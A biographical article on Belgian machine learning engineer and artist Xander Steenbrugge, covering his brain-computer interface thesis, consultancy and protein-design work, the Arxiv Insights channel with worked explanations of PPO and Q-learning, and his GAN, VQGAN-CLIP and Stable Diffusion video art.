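# Xander Steenbrugge: machine learning engineer, video educator and generative artist

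## Engineering studies and work in industry

Xander Steenbrugge is a Belgian machine learning engineer, YouTube educator and digital artist. In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2018 and 2019, Steenbrugge was head of applied research at ML6, a Belgian AI consultancy, and also explained research papers on a YouTube channel, Arxiv Insights. By 2020 he was freelancing, making video art with AI and working with a biotech start-up. By May 2024 he had co-founded Eden, which builds AI tools for artists.

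Almost everything public about Steenbrugge's career comes from interviews and short conference speaker biographies. Few of these give exact dates, and some contradict each other, including about what he studied.

### Ghent and the brain-computer thesis

In an April 2022 interview with onepointfour.co, *Ghost in the Machine Learning*, Steenbrugge said that he studied engineering at Ghent University, which gave him a grounding in mathematics, physics and programming. Analytics Vidhya called him a "computer-science engineer" in a 2018 speaker biography, *Xander Steenbrugge*, but a "civil engineer" in material from 2024. The course directory Riseupp also calls him a civil engineer and lists degrees in electrical engineering and business economics.

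The engineering labels probably all refer to the same education. Flemish universities give all graduates of their long engineering programmes, whatever their specialism, the title *burgerlijk ingenieur*, which translates literally as "civil engineer". The Belgian consultancy element61 uses the phrase this way in a profile of an unrelated employee, who took a bachelor's in "Civil Engineering with a major in Computer Science". So Steenbrugge most likely did not study civil engineering in the usual English sense. Riseupp is the only source for the business economics degree.

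Steenbrugge came to machine learning through his thesis on brain-computer interfaces, which translate a user's brain activity into commands in real time, for instance to move a cursor (Heskebeck, *On Calibration Algorithms for Real-Time Brain-Computer Interfaces*, 2023). He worked with EEG (electroencephalography), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the faint voltages that large groups of neurons produce together. The task was to classify "motor imagery", or imagined movement. Someone who imagines clenching the left hand produces brain activity that partly resembles that of a real movement, and a program can try to work out from the EEG which movement the person imagined.

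Brain-computer interfaces could help people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but cannot move or speak. Steenbrugge told onepointfour.co that these patients' motor cortex works fine but its signals do not reach the muscles. A computer that reads the signals directly from the brain gives patients a way to communicate. KU Leuven's course description for *Brain Computer Interfaces* lists people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, stroke, spinal cord injury and muscular dystrophy among those who could benefit.

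Steenbrugge has not named the algorithm he used in either of the interviews where the thesis comes up. The usual procedure in the field, which his own may or may not have followed, goes like this:

1. The subject imagines one movement or the other on cue, many times over, so that each stretch of EEG comes with a known label.
2. Engineers clean the signal, because blinks, muscle activity and electrical hum easily swamp it. In *EEG-Based Brain Computer Interface*, a student group at Delft did this with frequency filters and independent component analysis, a method that splits a mixed recording into separate sources so that the unwanted ones can go.
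3. They measure what the imagery did to the sensorimotor rhythm, a regular oscillation over the brain areas for movement and touch, which *Sensorimotor Rhythm as Control Signal in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* treats as the control signal. A common measure compares the rhythm's power during imagery, A, with its power at rest, R, as 100 × (A − R)/R per cent. Imagining the left hand typically weakens the rhythm over the right side of the head, which gives a negative number there, and the reverse holds for the right hand.
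4. A program finds the boundary that best separates the two patterns in the labelled recordings and applies it to new ones. The model often has to fit one particular user, as in the Delft thesis *Classification of Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2024), on telling left-hand from right-hand imagery.
5. The computer turns each decision into a command, such as "yes", "no" or a step of the cursor.

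Two imagined movements are enough for spelling, because five left-or-right choices in a row single out one of 2⁵ = 32 symbols, which covers the alphabet. But if the classifier gets each choice right 80% of the time, all five are right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and even at 95% the figure is only 77%. Accuracy is therefore the central problem, and it is hard to achieve. In *Development of EEG-Based BCI Application Using Machine Learning*, Roots lists the large differences between people's brain waves as one obstacle. At least one other Ghent student worked on the same task. *Mind control, de technologie nabij?*, a Flemish thesis from 2016, cites a 2011 Ghent master's thesis by S. Vercruysse on adaptive "common spatial patterns", a way of weighting the electrodes to make two kinds of imagery look as different as possible.

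It is unclear how far Steenbrugge's system progressed. Lionbridge, a company that supplies training data for AI, interviewed him in 2020, and the Chinese developer site CSDN reposted the piece. The interviewer wrote that he "helped build" a system with which locked-in patients manipulated physical objects. Two years later, Steenbrugge himself talked about patients communicating. Neither account includes an accuracy figure, a number of patients or the name of a clinic. A cautious reading is that he worked on the classification part of a technology meant for such patients, possibly within a larger team.

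Sources also differ on when this happened. In the written summary of a May 2024 interview with Analytics Vidhya, an Indian data-science company, Steenbrugge finds his passion for machine learning "during my PhD". But Analytics Vidhya's page for the same episode (2024) places the work on brain-computer interfaces in his master's thesis, which agrees with the biographies from 2018 and 2020. His doctoral work was on a different subject. The brain-computer interface work was almost certainly for his master's thesis, and the summary probably merges two stages of his education.

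### Consulting and ML6

In 2018, Analytics Vidhya wrote that Steenbrugge had worked as a machine learning consultant for four years. A year later, in the new edition of *Xander Steenbrugge*, it gave his experience as almost five years as a machine learning engineer, so he must have started around 2014. It is unclear whether he spent all of that time at ML6.

Most of the projects involved computer vision or language processing. The vision work covered object tracking (following an object from one video frame to the next), optical character recognition (turning a picture of text into machine-readable text) and image classification. The language work covered chatbots and sorting texts into categories. He used TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software libraries for building neural networks, on Google's cloud.

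A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, or weights. An image goes in as a list of pixel values. Each layer of the network multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products, puts the sums through a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces, say, one score for "cat" and one for "dog". At the start the weights are random and the scores mean nothing. Training is the process of setting the weights from examples. The engineer feeds in an image with a known label and computes a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the output was. Every weight w then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

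w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After many rounds of this, the network usually also gives the right answer for images that were not among the examples, which is the goal of training. In *Machine Learning in Action* (2022), published by ML6, the company's engineer Jeffrey Hagen used cats and dogs as an illustration, then turned to identifying malignant cells. The same method applies to both, and much of the work in a new project goes into the data and labels, which is partly why a consultant could work on so many kinds of client problem in four or five years.

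ML6 solves such problems for other companies. Its name is a play on MI6, the British intelligence service, with "ML" standing for machine learning. Teams of engineers, data specialists and project managers work on projects that last from a couple of months to years, and some staff combine client work with an internal research topic. The company now has more than 140 specialists and offices in Ghent, Amsterdam, Eindhoven, Berlin and Munich. When Steenbrugge worked there, conference organisers still introduced it as a "scale-up", a start-up in a phase of fast growth.

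Both Analytics Vidhya biographies describe Steenbrugge as ML6's head of applied machine learning research. *Xander Steenbrugge*, published in 2020 by the Belgian digital arts festival KIKK, describes the job best, saying that he led the applied research division and was in charge of bringing the latest research into ongoing projects. That work requires reading many new papers and judging which methods will work on a client's data, so it seems a natural fit with his YouTube channel about research papers. His biographers mention no client or finished product, which makes it hard to judge how well he did the job.

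By 2019 he also had a side project, trying out generative adversarial networks as a tool for digital artists. Unlike the classifier in the example above, which labels images, this type of network trains on a collection of images and then produces new ones that resemble them. KIKK introduced him in 2020 as an independent researcher and freelance artist, so he left ML6 at some point between the two biographies.

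### The doctorate

While at ML6, Steenbrugge began a PhD on deep reinforcement learning for industrial processes. Analytics Vidhya wrote in 2018 that he had "recently" started and repeated the sentence almost word for word in 2019, so 2018 is the better guide to when he began. Neither text names his university.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without being given the right answers. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to increase its reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network for part of this process, often as the policy. In a chemical reactor, the situation would be the current temperatures and concentrations, and the actions would be the settings for heating and ingredient flow. The reward might be based on the amount of product made, with a heavy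 penalty for overheating.

Reinforcement learning appeals to industry because many processes are too complicated and unpredictable for conventional control methods. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) starts from this limitation. Sobhani, Toliati and colleagues at the University of Antwerp compared an agent with the "golden batch", a human expert's reference run of a chemical process. The agent finished about 20% sooner with a comparable yield and kept the temperature within safe limits. Because agents learn by trial and error, one that experiments freely in a real factory will ruin batches or do worse damage. Engineers therefore generally train the agent in a simulation, and its performance in the factory depends heavily on how closely the simulation matches the real process.

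Steenbrugge probably did not finish his doctorate. KIKK's 2020 biography doesn't mention it, and Riseupp lists no degree above the two already mentioned. He may have the title and not advertise it, but speakers with a doctorate rarely leave it out. The topic was a sensible one for someone at a consultancy like ML6, which now sells "intelligent steering" of production lines, although nothing connects that product to his research.

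### Protein design and COVID-19

His next technical job was in biology. Lionbridge reported in its 2020 interview that he was working with a start-up that used machine learning for drug discovery. Riseupp describes him as a consultant to a biotech start-up in Boston. The company's name, "AMID Technologies", appears only in the 2024 interview summary. According to Steenbrugge, the company was in the early stages of AI-assisted protein design when the pandemic began, and it then designed proteins "that could potentially bind to the virus".

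This is very likely Amide Technologies, with the last letter missing. The Org's *Amide Technologies* describes a company that uses AI and a fast form of chemical synthesis to design and build proteins. The location also fits. The company's job advertisement, *Scientist, Protein Chemistry*, is for a post at its headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The supplier directory entry *Amide Technologies* lists it in Waltham, also near Boston, and gives its founding year as 2016. No page found from the company or its investors names Steenbrugge.

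Amide's later publicity is more about making proteins than designing them. In December 2023 it announced $16.5 million in funding for a manufacturing platform. BioSpace's *Amide Technologies Announces Complex Peptide Manufacturing Platform* traces the technology to a team at MIT that Mark Simon, by then Amide's chief executive, had led from 2011 to 2017. According to Engine Ventures, an Amide investor, the company's machines join amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, into chains of up to 120, compared with about 40 for the standard method. Reed Sturtevant, a partner at Engine Ventures and an Amide board member, said in the announcement on Business Wire that it could previously take months to get from the idea for a new protein to the protein itself. That delay matters a great deal to designers, who need the molecule made and tested to find out whether a computer design works.

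A COVID-19 binder is a small protein that can cover the part of the virus's spike that latches on to human cells, which stops the virus from getting in. *De novo design of picomolar SARS-CoV-2 miniprotein inhibitors* (Cao, Goreshnik and colleagues, 2020) describes such proteins, designed in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. The lead candidate, LCB1, protected human cells in the lab about as well as the best-known antibodies, according to the University of Washington's *Designed antiviral proteins inhibit SARS-CoV-2 in the lab*, and tests in rodents were under way by September 2020. Lee, Case and colleagues (2026), several of them from the same university, reported that another designed miniprotein, TRI2-2, protected against a number of the later Omicron forms of the virus.

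There is no comparable result for the designs Steenbrugge described. He gave no binding strength and mentioned no laboratory test, and no paper on them is known. "Could potentially bind" may mean only that a computer model scored them well. He remained interested in the subject. In 2021 he made a video about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, titled *AlphaFold and the Grand Challenge to solve protein folding*, and in a 2024 interview he still recommended the AlphaFold papers and the work of Baker's lab to newcomers. He also said in the interview that Arxiv Insights had led him to opportunities in America and eventually to Eden.

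## The Arxiv Insights channel and the reinforcement learning course

Steenbrugge started Arxiv Insights around 2017, while working as a machine learning consultant. The exact date of the first upload is uncertain, but conference organisers were introducing him as a YouTube vlogger by 2018. The channel is named after arXiv, the website where machine learning researchers post most of their papers, usually before a journal or conference has accepted them. In the channel description, which *Best YouTube Channels to Learn Data Science* reproduces, Steenbrugge writes that he reads "a ton of papers", but that papers can be dry and slow to get through and people are lazy, so he summarises his main take-aways "from a technical point of view" for a bigger audience.

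### Videos and audience

The channel has always had few videos for its size. Synced's *2019 in Review*, a list of ten essential AI channels, listed it with 42,400 subscribers in December 2019. A month later it had about 45,000 subscribers and 11 videos. *Best YouTube Channels to Learn Data Science*, which is undated but probably from before July 2021, still listed 11 videos, but subscribers had grown by almost half to 66,900. Riseupp's *Machine Learning Expert and AI Educator*, a later instructor biography that is also undated, gives more than 75,000.

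The most likely explanation is that people looking for an introduction to a topic kept finding the old videos. *An introduction to Reinforcement Learning* had about 653,000 views by September 2024, several times the channel's subscriber count. Uploading often does seem to build an audience faster, though. Yannic Kilcher, who reads through papers on camera, had 5,390 subscribers when Synced made its list. By the later list, he had 80,500 subscribers and 217 videos, or fewer than 400 subscribers per video, compared with about 6,000 for Steenbrugge.

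Steenbrugge has not explained how he chooses papers. Judging by the known topics, he favors methods that many people will need to understand over that week's new papers. His videos on reinforcement learning, policy gradients and generative adversarial networks each use one or two papers to introduce a family of techniques.

The AlphaFold video of 27 July 2021, the latest with a known date, is closer to news, as it came out within two weeks of DeepMind's paper in *Nature*. It draws on the interest in proteins Steenbrugge had developed at the biotech start-up, and is also the best record of how he builds an explanation. He spends the first twelve of its 31 minutes on background: the folding problem, the first AlphaFold, and the comparison of related protein sequences that both versions rely on. He then turns to AlphaFold 2, spending about four minutes on the part of the network that processes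 those sequences and nine on the part that produces the three-dimensional structure. Under the video he links to the code, a blog post on the geometry involved and an open-source attempt to reproduce the system.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, recommended Steenbrugge's video that November as a "great introductory video" for getting a feel for how many innovations AlphaFold 2 had required. This is probably the strongest endorsement the channel has had, since Hassabis was able to notice mistakes, although he also had an interest in publicizing AlphaFold. The video had 66,027 views at one undated count, about a tenth as many as the reinforcement learning introduction.

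Other reviewers mostly praised the clarity. Synced called the content "clear and reliable" but remarked that other channels on its list published more often. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Parhi, at the University of Wisconsin, recommended the introductory video as accessible to academics but added that it "doesn't go into a lot of depth". Parhi referred readers to Andrej Karpathy's blog post on building a Pong-playing agent, then to a textbook for the technical details. That seems a fair way to use the video. The policy gradients video is more technical and requires some background.

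### Learning from delayed reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns only from its rewards, which often come late. In the video game Pong, for example, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent sees the screen (the state, s), moves its paddle up or down (the action, a) and gets a reward of +1 when its opponent misses, −1 when it misses and 0 the rest of the time. A rally can involve a hundred paddle movements before the agent gets a nonzero reward, and it then has to work out which of those movements mattered.

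The quantity it tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point scored 50 steps from now is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, of a point scored immediately. The value of a state is the average return the agent gets if it starts there and follows its policy. In *Introduction to Policy Gradient Methods*, Darwiche Domingues describes the whole problem as finding the policy with the highest value.

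There are two main ways to do that. Value-based methods estimate how good each action is in each state, then pick the best one. Policy-based methods skip the estimate and adjust the policy directly. They work better when the actions are continuous, as *Week 3* of the Deep RL Course points out. A robot arm, for example, can apply any amount of force to a joint, so it has no short list of actions to compare.

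Policy gradient methods are policy-based. The policy is usually a neural network with weights θ that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action, π(a|s). The agent plays for a while, choosing actions at random according to these probabilities. Afterwards the program works out an advantage, A, for every action taken: how much better or worse things went than the value of the state had suggested. If the expected return was 5 and the agent got 7, A is +2. The weights then move like this:

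θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely, and η is again the step size. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This assigns credit crudely, since useless movements in a winning rally get the same encouragement as good ones. It works because good movements turn up more often in winning rallies than in losing ones, so the errors roughly cancel over thousands of rallies. But it takes a great deal of play, and the basic version discards the data after one update because the recorded games came from the old policy.

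### PPO and the clipped objective

An obvious remedy is to use each batch of games for several updates, but the later updates then rely on games played by an older policy. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, reusing samples requires small policy updates. Unlike a classifier, which still sees the same pictures after a bad training step, a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, so a bad step also harms the data it learns from next. If the policy shifts too far, the agent may stop visiting some states altogether and never collect the data that would correct its mistake.

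Steenbrugge's video on policy gradients leads up to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. He presents it as an attempt to balance sample efficiency, meaning how much the agent learns from a given amount of play, against the complexity of the code. An earlier method, Trust Region Policy Optimization, limited how far the new policy could move from the old one, but its mathematics made it awkward to program. PPO achieves much of the same effect with a short formula. The uses he mentions include Atari games, robot control and OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2.

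PPO starts from a ratio that compares the policy being trained with the one that played the games:

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

(This r has nothing to do with the rewards above. The notation is unfortunate but standard.) If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.25 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.40, r is 1.6. At the start of each round the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. The program then adjusts the weights to increase

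the average of min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A)

over all the recorded actions. A is the advantage, as before. The small number ε, often 0.2, sets how much change the method rewards. The clip function leaves r alone if it lies between 1−ε and 1+ε, here 0.8 and 1.2, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Min takes the smaller of the two products.

Suppose the action with r = 1.6 had an advantage of +2. The unclipped product is 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the term is the smaller value, 2.4. With an advantage of −2, the products are −3.2 and −2.4. The smaller is the unclipped −3.2, so clipping has no effect. The table also includes the two cases where the action has become half as likely.

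| Advantage A | Old → new probability | r | rA | Clipped product | Term used | Remaining push on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.25 → 0.40 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| −2 | 0.25 → 0.40 | 1.6 | −3.2 | −2.4 | −3.2 | down |
| +2 | 0.25 → 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | up |
| −2 | 0.25 → 0.125 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |

In the first row, a good action has already become 60% more likely. The term stays at 2.4 however much further r rises, so raising the probability again based on this batch brings no benefit. In the second row, a bad action has become more likely. This can easily happen because all actions share the same weights, and an improvement for one state can make another worse. If the formula capped the loss at −2.4, the term would be flat here too, and lowering the probability slightly would not improve it. Because the formula leaves the term at −3.2,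 any reduction in the probability improves it, which pushes the program to correct the error. The bottom two rows follow the same logic in reverse.

Clipping only removes the incentive to go further in a direction that already looked good, so updates for other actions can still push r well past 1.2. Many implementations therefore also measure the overall change in the policy and stop early if it gets too large.

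PPO is still in use, now often for training language models. Slides for a 2025 University of Washington course describe the current approaches to this training as all based on policy gradients. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* covers PPO, then newer and generally simpler variants such as GRPO. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt instead of estimating value separately.

### The edX course and the Atari session

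Steenbrugge also taught the value-based approach in *Fundamentals of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an online course that Learn Ventures offered through edX. According to OpenCourser, it ran for eight weeks at two to six hours a week. A certificate cost $75, and Findcourses lists a free option for students who did not need one. Students had to be proficient in Python, and some knowledge of basic probability helped.

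Careervira's *Fundamentals of Deep Reinforcement Learning* briefly introduces his two co-instructors. Shalev NessAiver had taught programming for 15 years. Frank Washburn had researched cancer proteins at the US National Institutes of Health and tracked endangered monk seals. It is unclear which of the three wrote which part.

The syllabus, which Class Central's *Fundamentals of Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives in order, begins with bandit problems. A bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and the player wants to win as much as possible. Suppose machine A pays one coin 40% of the time and machine B 60% of the time. If A happens to pay on the first try and B doesn't, a player who always picks the machine with the better record will stay with A for ever. A's average can never fall back to zero, and B never gets a second chance. An "epsilon-greedy" agent avoids this by picking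 a machine at random some of the time, say 10%, and the best-looking one otherwise. (The epsilon here is a different number from the one in PPO.)

In a bandit problem, pulling a lever doesn't change what the player faces next. The course then moves to Markov decision processes, where it does. There the best action depends on everything that could follow, and the Bellman equation makes this manageable:

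Q(s, a) = R + γ · (average over possible next states s′ of the largest Q(s′, a′))

Q(s, a) is the best return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, and a′ stands for the actions available in the next state. The equation breaks a long problem into single steps, so there is no need to list every possible route. For example, in a corridor of three squares with an exit worth 10 at the right-hand end, and with γ set to 0.9, stepping right from the last square is worth 10. From the middle square it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and from the first it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

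That calculation requires knowing in advance where each action leads. Dynamic programming, the next topic, shares this limitation. Q-learning, where the course ends up, does without such knowledge. The agent begins with a table of guesses, acts, and after every step moves one guess part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (R + γ · largest Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

With α = 0.5 and all guesses at zero, the first walk through the corridor changes only the last square's value, from 0 to 5. On the second walk, the middle square rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 and the last one to 7.5. The values spread backwards from the exit, one square per walk, and with enough walks approach 8.1, 9 and 10. Because the update uses the best next action rather than the one the agent took, Q-learning can also learn from old or random play, which the syllabus calls off-policy learning.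 PPO can't learn freely from such play, which is why it needs the clipping.

Despite the word "deep" in its title, the course left neural networks to a part II. Steenbrugge had already covered that step in 2018, in a one-hour Analytics Vidhya conference session called *Building your first intelligent agent to play video games*. The plan was to write an agent in PyTorch, train it on Atari games on a rented cloud machine and then look at its playing style. The agent used DQN, or deep Q-network, an algorithm that replaces the table of Q values with a neural network. A table works for three squares but not for a video game, because the agent will almost never see exactly the same screen twice, and a network can give similar estimates for similar screens. DQN typically needs millions of frames to play well, and an hour is very little time for that, so the audience probably saw a simple game or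 an agent that Steenbrugge had trained beforehand.

The course reached far fewer people than the videos. Truescho's *Fundamentals of Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts enrolment at 2,109, compared with 653,000 views for the introductory video. Many who enrolled in the free course may never have finished it. There is no good evidence on how much people learned from the course or the videos.

Video works well for explaining something like the minimum in PPO's formula, which looks arbitrary until someone walks through the cases, but it can't show viewers whether they have understood. In Q-learning, for instance, replacing the largest next Q value with that of the action the agent actually took gives a different algorithm, SARSA. The change is a single line of code, which a viewer could easily miss. A student filling in that line in one of the course's Python notebooks has to choose between the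 two versions, and can run both to compare the results. The course doesn't offer the practice needed to use PPO itself, but Steenbrugge links to two working implementations under the policy gradient video, one in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow.

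## Video art made with generative models

Steenbrugge began making video art in his spare time in 2019, while still at ML6. He wanted images that move with music, and by 2023 he had worked with three kinds of generative model (neural networks that produce images). Each switch gave him more control over what an image shows but made smooth motion harder to achieve. Much of the code he wrote therefore dealt with motion.

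### Neural Synesthesia

The first series takes its name from synaesthesia, a rare condition in which the senses mix and some people hear colours. Steenbrugge told Lionbridge in 2020 that coding the first video took over six months. A blog post, *Neural Synesthesia*, praised the series in October 2019, so he probably started that spring or earlier. He told onepointfour.co in April 2022 that he took up AI art "about two years ago", but that date is too late.

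He used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which *Artistic Strategies to Guide Neural Networks* (2023) calls a dominant element of AI art for much of the preceding decade. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training collection. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this quantity, and the generator to decrease it:

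average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

If the discriminator gives a generated image a 10% chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If the generator improves until that chance is 50%, the term falls to about −0.69. The generator never receives the training images and learns about them only through the discriminator's scores. It eventually produces images that resemble the collection, usually without copying it.

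Once the model is trained, the artist needs only the generator. Its input is a list of numbers (512 in StyleGAN, the NVIDIA model Steenbrugge used), which act as the coordinates of a point in a "latent space". Each point gives an image, and nearby points usually give similar ones. To turn one image into another, a program moves between their points in small steps and makes a frame at each.

A GAN's transition between two pictures differs from ordinary morphing, although one Slashdot reader wrote, "Artist discovers morphing, dresses it in AI word salad." Morphing stretches and fades two existing pictures into each other, so the halfway frame is a mixture of the two. A GAN makes a new picture at the halfway point, perhaps a third face that looks like neither of the others.

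In Neural Synesthesia, the music moves the point. Steenbrugge's program first applies a Fourier transform, which breaks a short stretch of sound into its frequencies. At the CD standard of 44,100 measurements a second and 30 video frames a second, each frame covers 1,470 measurements, enough to separate frequencies about 30 Hz apart. The program then separates the melody from the beats. On a chart of frequency against time, a held note is a horizontal line, while a drum hit is a vertical one because it briefly contains many frequencies at once. Filters that keep only one kind of line can therefore separate them. These steps produce three signals: the frequencies at each moment, the energy of the melody, and the beats.

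Steenbrugge has not described exactly how these signals steer the point. A simple rule would be to move it 1% of the way from A to B in every frame and a further 5% on a strong beat, so that the picture changes slowly in quiet passages and jumps on the drumbeats. Other programmers give each of the twelve notes of the scale its own point and average those points according to how loud each note is, so each chord has its own look that returns whenever the chord is played. Google's *GANterpretations* also matches GAN video to the frequencies in a recording.

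On Blackdove, a digital art platform, Steenbrugge describes training a single model to learn a visual style from images. He chooses the music only after training, extracts its features and feeds them to the model, then edits and rearranges the output by hand. Futurism's account is correct, but the October 2019 blog post wrongly describes two GANs that teach each other how to respond to music. The blogger probably confused two GANs with the two networks inside a single GAN.

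The look of a video depends heavily on the image collection. Steenbrugge picked images for their beauty, many from sets he had saved over the years. Most GAN papers use more than 50,000 images, but for a performance at Tate Modern in London he had only 3,000, which he expanded to about 70,000 by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering them. He also saves training time by starting from a GAN that has already learned basic shapes and textures from a large collection.

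Such heavy alteration would spoil a model of realistic faces, because the discriminator would learn to treat upside-down faces as real and the generator would learn to make them. Swirls of paint, however, still look right upside down. The method adds no new subjects, so the model's variety is still limited by the 3,000 pictures in the collection. By mid-2020 Steenbrugge was using newer techniques for small collections and could train a GAN on a few hundred images.

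Several of the works depended on other people. For Steenbrugge's piece in the 2020 AI Art Gallery, an online exhibition, AI Art Online credits @pbaylies with training the StyleGAN2 model and @kuplasound with the music. The model was trained on thousands of existing paintings. It may well be the same one that is called "my AI model" in the description of another Steenbrugge video, *When the painting comes to life*, which also mentions thousands of paintings. One of the 2019 videos uses "Raindrops" by Kupla and j'san, and another shows two changing faces side by side, set to techno by Dettmann and Klock. For "A visual meditation created by AI", with music by Deru, Steenbrugge used GAN images as textures in Blender, a 3D graphics program. He also considers the AI model a collaborator.

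People soon wanted to use the technique on their own music, so Steenbrugge turned it into a website, wzrd.ai. He wrote the machine learning code, and his friend Arthur Cnops built the front end and the cloud system that adds computers when demand rises. According to G2's *Wzrd Reviews*, the site detects percussion and harmony in a track and generates matching visuals, and is meant for musicians, advertisers and event organisers. Work on the site was under way by July 2020, when Steenbrugge said that the technology was nearly good enough for the immersive experiences he had in mind, but that people who don't code lacked tools for using it.

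### "Exotic Contents" and DreamScapes

A GAN trained on paintings produces paintings, but the user can't specify the scene. Steenbrugge's next method started from a written prompt. He used it for "Exotic Contents", a video of almost six minutes for the electronic musician Max Cooper, released in early 2022.

Cooper was making an album, *Unspoken Words*, about the difficulty of communicating in language, and wanted an AI system to interpret the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in pictures. He and Steenbrugge settled on the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein's early book on how language relates to reality. The video's title comes from a thought experiment in Wittgenstein's later work, in which everyone has a box containing a "beetle" that nobody else can see. Cooper calls the beetle "our exotic contents". maff.tv's *Max Cooper* (2022) includes statements from both Cooper and Steenbrugge.

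The method combines two networks. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of images with captions. It converts an image into one list of numbers and a text into another, and the lists are similar if the text fits the image. VQGAN makes the pictures. As Schölzel (2022), in *CLIP-Guided Image Synthesis*, explains, it summarises an image patch by patch in a grid of codes, z, which a decoder can turn back into pixels. The program starts from an arbitrary grid, decodes it, and measures how badly the picture fits the prompt:

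L = 1 − similarity(CLIP(image), CLIP(prompt))

It then changes the grid slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this, often hundreds of times. Classifiers are trained the same way, except that here the weights of both networks stay fixed and only the picture changes. *VQGAN-CLIP* compares this to DeepDream, an earlier program that also altered an image step by step to match a label. It also points out the value of building cheaply on existing models, since training large ones is expensive; the low cost was an advantage for someone working alone.

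All this produces a still image. To get the feeling of flying through a scene, Steenbrugge added a loop:

1. VQGAN and CLIP make an image from the prompt.
2. Another neural network estimates the depth of every pixel, meaning how far away the thing it shows would be.
3. The program uses the depths to place all the pixels in a virtual 3D scene.
4. It moves the camera slightly, for instance forwards, and works out where each pixel now appears.
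5. The shifted picture becomes the basis for the next frame.

When the camera moves forwards by a distance d, a pixel at depth Z ends up Z/(Z − d) times as far from the centre of the picture as before. If two pixels are both 100 pixels from the centre, one showing a hill 10 metres away and the other a figure 2 metres away, a camera movement of 1 metre puts the hill at 100 × 10/9, or about 111, and the figure at 100 × 2/1 = 200. Near things move further across the picture than distant ones, and viewers see that as depth. The shift also leaves holes where the figure used to hide the background. In this kind of animation, the image generator usually runs for a few more steps on the shifted picture, which fills the holes and keeps the frame sharp. Errors in the depth estimate matter less than in a film of a real street, because nobody knows what the generated scene should look like.

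Everything ran in Python, without Blender this time. Writing his own code also let Steenbrugge limit each scene to its own palette. He rendered footage every night, looked through it in the morning and adjusted the code to get more of whatever had surprised him. Although he had written all the code, "the video was not 'designed' by me" in the traditional way, he said in The Ransom Note's *Max Cooper collaborates with AI specialist on the second release*. The video came with a timed list of its prompts, so viewers can check each image against its prompt.

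In *Max Cooper 'Exotic Contents' by Xander Steenbrugge*, Knight (2022) called the video "mindblowing". The blog post *Max Cooper* said it "must be one of the first of its kind", but noted that readers could already turn words into images with the website Night Cafe Studio. The video's novelty was in its camera movement and its match with the music. The post also said that AI images contort faces and words, and described this as part of their charm.

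Steenbrugge learned to write prompts largely through DreamScapes, a collection of 500 AI works whose prompts he spent months refining. He sold the works as NFTs, blockchain records of who owns a digital file. Rees (2022), who interviewed him about the collection, describes landscapes, portraits and objects that merge, such as a cloud that becomes a face. Thirteen of the works are looping videos, and Rees wished there were more. Steenbrugge kept the code private. "The code is art", he told Rees, and he thought that ready-made tools have a "flattening" effect on the work of artists who use them. Rees reported that part of the code was going into Abraham, a project by the artist Gene Kogan to build an autonomous AI artist. Steenbrugge later recommended Rees's account as "fantastic", so it presumably represents him fairly.

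### "Voyage through Time"

Later in 2022 Steenbrugge moved to Stable Diffusion, a free text-to-image model that came out that August. His video "Voyage through Time", set to Cooper's "Order from Chaos", follows evolution and human history in what looks like one continuous shot.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its training begins with an image from the collection, to which the program adds a known amount of random noise:

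noisy image = a · image + b · noise, with a² + b² = 1

The network receives the noisy image and the caption and predicts the noise. For example, if one value in the image is 0.5, with a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and a noise value of 1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the program can recover the original value as (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. The prediction is only rough when the noise is heavy, so the program makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, with a fresh prediction at each step. The prompt influences every prediction, and a number called the seed determines the starting noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which greatly reduces the computing needed.

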